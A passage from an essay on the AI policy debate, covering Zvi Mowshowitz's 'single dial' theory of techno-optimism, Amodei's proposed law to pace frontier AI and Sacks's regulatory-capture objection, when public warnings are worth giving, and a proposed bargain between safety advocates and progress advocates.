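Michael Nielsen, a physicist who helped found the field of quantum computing, worries more about dangerous knowledge than about rebellious machines. A deeper understanding of nature gives people new powers, and some of those could be cheap and easy to use. He asks what would happen if science uncovered a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way for a small group to cause a catastrophe. AI could speed up the discovery of such recipes whether or not it obeyed its makers. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen treats this as a problem that optimists have to solve by building up safety along with capability. The manifesto says that more technology can solve any problem that technology creates, but Nielsen worries that a recipe for ruin might be discovered before there is a solution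 to it.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are further from Silicon Valley optimism. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations adapt slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They want institutions reformed and society made more resilient to AI's failures. These recommendations don't fit on a line from "faster" to "slower", because someone could follow them while building either more quickly or at the present speed.

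These writers weaken Mowshowitz's explanation of why some techno-optimists believe in a single dial, though they don't refute his claim that some do. If what they saw in public life forced thoughtful supporters of technology to speak in blunt slogans, Buterin and Nielsen should have felt that pressure too, yet they published long, qualified essays for much the same readers.

### Amodei, Sacks and regulatory capture

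In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the company with the best claim to be ahead, called for the industry to slow down. VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the direction. On 30 November Amodei followed with an outline for a law.

He asked for a narrow exception in almost the form that Mowshowitz had described. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, begins with his early career as a biologist and his hope that AI will cure diseases. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first, but he wants to move slowly enough to get through the most dangerous stretch. His law would rest on five principles:

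- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to submit to testing and audits.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement.
- Government would have a part in setting the pace at the frontier.

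VandeHei and Allen add that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or a release.

David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now co-chairs the president's science council, called the plan "regulatory capture". Economists use this term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argued that a giant with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that these costs would crush the many small firms that adapt models for particular businesses.

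The charge comes directly from Andreessen's June 2023 essay, with its sincere Baptists and profiteering Bootleggers. Andreessen said there that big AI companies should build "as fast and aggressively as they can", but that government must not let them capture their regulators or form a protected cartel. Sacks used the same word in September 2026, when he told the companies to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he has dropped the Bootlegger story, which depends on motives, whereas a fixed cost burdens a small firm even if everyone who proposed it was sincere.

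This objection differs from the one the dial predicts. A believer in the dial should dislike any public call to slow AI, but Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He may have meant this as a taunt and expected no company to agree. Even so, he objected to a state-run approval process and proposed to rely on product liability and market pressure. Roberts's suggestion on EconTalk that people divide over control more than over progress describes Sacks better than Mowshowitz's original model does.

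Two commentators who want AI regulated make the same objection, and neither is defending progress against its enemies. Dave Karpf thinks an unregulated race among a few companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Timothy Noah of The New Republic (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

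Careful drafting can address capture, which is another way capture differs from the dial. If small firms can't afford an audit, a law can exempt them, as New York's does with its revenue threshold. The exemption leaves a gap, because small models that anyone can download and alter carry their own risks, as VandeHei and Allen note. Sacks prefers liability, which leaves a larger gap. Liability makes a company pay after it has done harm, and it deters well when the harm is a crashed car or a leaked database. It doesn't deter a company that expects to be bankrupt, and it can't help after an accident that leaves nobody to sue. For extinction risk, a rule has to apply before the system exists, and Sacks rejects rules of that kind.

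## What to say in public if the dial is real

The fifth step of the argument concludes that if the public hears every warning about AI as Boo Progress, a sensible person should give up on nuance and praise progress by whatever means work. This conclusion needs a reason to prefer slogans to keeping quiet, or to speaking carefully for the few people who will understand.

### Arguments as soldiers

Mowshowitz describes the result of taking that step with a phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who founded LessWrong: "Arguments are soldiers." Yudkowsky wrote in *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007) that once people know which side they are on in politics, they defend every argument that helps it and attack every argument that seems to help the enemy, because conceding even one point feels like betraying their own side.

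Mowshowitz thinks this habit explains the name-calling in 2023, the standards of proof people applied only to their opponents, and the arguments they kept repeating after they had been answered. His practical objection is that nobody can design careful measures against extinction in such a debate.

Specialists read the same columns and blogs as everyone else. This weakens one answer a believer in the dial could give, that specialists can get the details right in private while the public hears slogans. A congressional aide who reads that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster can't tell whether the author believes it or wrote it for the voters. Once readers suspect that a writer picks claims for their effect, they have less reason to trust that writer in private too.

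The slogans may also fail. Jason Crawford wants much more progress and founded The Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes its study and defence. He has argued that mainstream culture is so afraid of technology that people will never accept a cavalier approach. If he is right, telling frightened people that there is nothing to fear will mostly make them trust the speaker less.

### One dial or two

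Mowshowitz is willing to turn up a single dial, AI included, partly because he bets that a richer society would handle AI better. He thinks people in a growing economy are less hostile to each other, feel freer to speak up when something looks wrong, and have a future worth making sacrifices for.

Mowshowitz would rather have a second dial for progress in everything except AI, and hopes that turning it up would ease the pressure to rush AI. This is plausible for techno-optimists who hold on to AI because they are losing on every other kind of progress. It is less plausible for the companies building AI. They race because their rivals are close behind and the potential reward is enormous, and progress elsewhere, such as cheaper housing, would not change either of those reasons.

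A reader on Zvi Mowshowitz's Substack doubted that anyone could turn up the second dial without AI. The reader argued that people in rich countries are just comfortable enough to be terrified of losing that comfort, so they resist the risks that progress requires. Low birth rates will also leave fewer workers to support more old people. Changing anything physical takes the consent of a great many people, but someone working in a basement can still make a discovery in software. On this view, AI has to come first, and regulating it would block the only remaining path to progress. California's housing law is a small sign that the second dial can move without AI, though Mowshowitz wants far more than one law.

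### When a misheard warning is worth giving

A person can be nearly sure that the public will misunderstand a warning and still have good reason to give it. The following example is an illustration and does not appear in the essay. Suppose that people understand the warning with probability *p*, and society then gains *B*. Otherwise they hear only Boo Progress, and society loses *H*. Compared with silence, speaking pays when

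*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*.

Suppose *p* is 0.1 and *B* is 100, so the expected gain is 10. If *H* is 5, the expected loss is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, and the warning is worth giving. If *H* is 20, the expected loss is 18, and silence is better. The gain and loss are equal when *H* is about 11. Believing in the dial means believing that *p* is small, but the fifth step also requires *H* to be large. Much of *H* is spillover into other fields, for which there is little evidence.

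One LessWrong commenter objected that cheering on powerful AI makes no sense even if the dial is real. The commenter expected such AI within a decade or two whatever people said, and thought it would probably go badly, but that speaking against it would delay it a little and improve the odds. In the example, AI arriving that soon leaves little time for lost houses and medicines to add up, which keeps *H* low, and a high chance of disaster makes *B* large. If even a misheard warning causes useful delay, *H* is negative and speaking is worthwhile at any *p*. Another commenter replied that many people don't expect any of this soon, or don't think delay would help. They would use different numbers, and the dial's existence doesn't determine which numbers are right.

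The example also compares warning only with silence, while the fifth step recommends cheering. Cheering is also harmful if it speeds up dangerous AI, so showing that warnings backfire would not be enough to justify slogans. Cowen had said in a lecture that he was tired of talking about extinction risk and hesitated to mention it. Mowshowitz suggested that, instead of cheering, he politely decline to discuss it in public and explain why.

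Mowshowitz also gives a hypothetical that is awkward for people who want to sound the alarm. During the pandemic, you have strong evidence that Covid has a 50% chance of mutating into an extinction risk unless the whole world suppresses it. You warn everyone you can, and few people believe you. Slightly harsher restrictions would barely help. Only a bold research project combined with real suppression would, and politicians won't consider either. Joining the camp that always wants more restrictions would probably make matters worse. Mowshowitz asks what you should have done and answers only, "Good question."

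Here *B* is as large as it could be, but *p* may be so close to zero that an ordinary public warning does only the harm. Mowshowitz fears that AI is such a case because he expects clumsy rules to do little to prevent extinction. The most promising first step is to raise *p* by winning over some of the people loudly arguing the opposite.

### The bargain

Mowshowitz therefore offered believers in the dial a trade. Both sides want to live and want the dial higher, but each thinks the other is breaking faith. He thinks they use nonsense to dismiss attempts to keep everyone alive, and they think he keeps pushing the dial down even though he knows better.

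Mowshowitz first asked for a frank discussion of the model, including how far it is true and what evidence would change anyone's mind. He argued that believers had nothing to lose, because most people will ignore so subtle a conversation if the dial is real, and everyone needs a better model if it isn't. This argument is a little too neat, because the discussion could produce a blunt message that the public would easily understand, such as "Famous investor admits he didn't mean it."

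Next, people worried about extinction would focus more on persuading specialists, officials and AI companies, who can follow a detailed argument. In return, techno-optimists would privately support that effort.

They could also ask less often for a slowdown and more often for money for safety work. Geoffrey Hinton had suggested that developers spend about as much on making sure AI doesn't kill us as on making it more capable. Mowshowitz admitted that even Anthropic's ratio was far lower, but he didn't find the idea absurd, since human beings devote most of their resources to civilising one another. He paired it with Crawford's "solutionism". In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, Crawford complains that pessimists about AI ignore its benefits and optimists dismiss its risks. He wants people to acknowledge the risks and plan how to solve them.

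It is hard to object to that, which is a weakness because people who disagree about slowing down can both accept it. One reader of Crawford's essay distinguished an optimistic version of solutionism, in which almost any serious attempt at safety works and mistakes are mild, from a pessimistic one, in which the first ten ideas fail for complicated reasons and one error could doom everybody. Optimistic solutionists can build at full speed while they work on safety, but pessimistic ones may need to stop until they have an answer, which brings back the demand for a slowdown that the trade was supposed to replace.

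Finally, people worried about AI would campaign for progress in housing, energy, immigration and science, and for everyday uses of AI. Techno-optimists would shift their attention to the same fields.

A LessWrong commenter doubted that the worried side could deliver its half of the bargain. AI frightens people for many reasons, so a mass movement to shut it down might arise whatever the two sides agreed, and it might be stupider if specialists in extinction risk stayed out of it. The Sanders bill supports this, since no agreement between bloggers and investors could have kept a senator from proposing a ban. The commenter thought it more practical to offer things the worried side controls. Its funders could pay for other kinds of technology, and its lobbyists could lobby against regulations that everyone agrees are bad.

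### What became of it

Some parts of the trade happened, though often for reasons unconnected with Mowshowitz. Crawford had been asking effective altruists for years where they and he really disagreed. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, and its donors fund much of the work on extinction risk.) In June 2024 he discussed this with Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine. Their discussion, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, comes close to the conversation Mowshowitz wanted. Its subtitle expresses the hope that Andreessen won't read it "and polarize everyone again."

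Crawford says there that "there is not a single dial of progress" and that people can and should steer which technologies they create. He finds it hard to know in advance which ones will do harm. He hears plenty of support for steering in the abstract but little analysis of particular fields, and he says that without such analysis the idea turns into calls to halt. Collier concedes that reasonable fears of nuclear weapons contributed to a disastrous overregulation of nuclear power, and that people worried about AI could easily repeat the mistake.

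Collier and Crawford agree most easily about things to build. Both want germicidal lamps that use far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light. Collier's friends value them as a defence against engineered pandemics, and Crawford hopes they will nearly eliminate respiratory disease. Both also favour testing AI models thoroughly. But Crawford opposes licences for large training runs and any new agency that must approve AI systems before release. Collier has no fixed position on particular measures and thinks a competent regulator can help an industry, as in aviation. The friendliest exchange between the two movements therefore left open the question of compulsory limits, though a narrow exception for the most powerful AI may need them.

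Other conversations also covered AI in detail. When Patel interviewed Cowen at the Progress Conference in 2024, they spent about fifteen minutes on AI and economic growth and under four on effective altruism and progress studies. Mowshowitz then spent several hours answering the part on AI and growth. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular with effective altruists, interviewed Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Ball warned that premature rules are hard to undo, but allowed exceptions and proposed regulating companies instead of setting thresholds for computing power. These are arguments about AI on its merits, as Mowshowitz had asked for, but they don't test his theory about why people avoid such arguments.

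The quiet private effort fared worse, as the dispute moved from private talks with officials into election advertising. Leicht's *Failing the Future* describes how Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include Andreessen's firm, attacked Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The attacks brought Bores donations and support, and safety-minded donors were spending too. Leicht thinks this could backfire on the accelerationists, because moderate politicians may decide that fighting them is a quick way to get publicity and money.

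Safety work did not get matching funding either. In late 2025, Mowshowitz and the podcast host Nathan Labenz had both been advising a fund that supports AI safety. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, they agreed that the field had many more worthy projects than it could fund.

Mowshowitz has continued his own work on other fields, which he began before he offered the trade. Balsa Research's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists repealing the Jones Act as his policy group's first priority, with reforming environmental review and making energy infrastructure easier to build as later aims. Balsa Research's *Balsa Update and General Thank You* adds housing "and inevitably AI". The Jones Act of 1920 requires ships carrying cargo between American ports to be American-built, American-owned and American-crewed. In *Repeal the Jones Act of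 1920*, Mowshowitz writes that after a century the country sends almost nothing by sea between its own ports and builds almost no ocean-going ships. By 2026 he could claim only a partial waiver of the Act, which he counted as a small victory.

### Bostrom's wrecking ball

Mowshowitz returned to the dial in late 2023, after an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of AI to a wide readership. Bostrom spent about four-fifths of the interview on those dangers, then said there was a small but growing chance that fear would go too far and lead to a permanent ban, so that humanity never built advanced AI. He still wanted slightly more concern about AI, but he compared public alarm to "a big wrecking ball" that nobody can control finely.

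Several people who dismiss extinction risk announced that Bostrom had repented. Cowen linked to one such account with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist", alluding to a name the investor Peter Thiel had given Bostrom. This is good evidence for the dial in one respect, since they treated a careful statement as a vote for progress. But the people who did this were writers and investors who follow AI closely, and the general public had little to do with it.

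In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Mowshowitz recognised his own worry, applied within AI, in the image of the wrecking ball. But he also argued against it, writing that Bostrom had raised concern about extinction proportionally far more than general unease about AI. He quoted the AI safety educator Rob Miles, who expected society to overreact and underreact at once, taking dramatic steps that achieve little and neglecting simple ones that would help more. A single scale of "reaction" can't represent both. Mowshowitz added that better-aimed measures need less fear behind them, so anyone who wants less alarm should help improve the measures.

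If no middle path existed, Mowshowitz wrote, he would choose never to build advanced AI. He thought that would be tragic, but far less tragic than everyone dying. He would accept some risk of everyone dying in order to build it, up to a limit somewhere above 2% and far below 50%, but he thought the actual risk was higher than his limit.

In June he had said that he would turn a single dial up and take his chances. The two answers are compatible, because the June dial also controlled housing, medicine and everything else, and he hoped that a healthier society would make wiser decisions about AI. The later case concerns only AI. Still, the June answer depends heavily on that hope. If that hope is wrong, he would be accepting a risk that he rejects when he considers AI alone.

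By late 2025, Mowshowitz was explaining some bad arguments differently. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the White House was treating AI as an ordinary technology and acting as if machines with human-level abilities were not coming. He traced this largely to Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on and wanted to sell more of them to China. An official who repeats a supplier's sales pitch may have no theory about how much nuance the public can handle. Asked what people should do, Mowshowitz said, among other things, that they should say what they really think.
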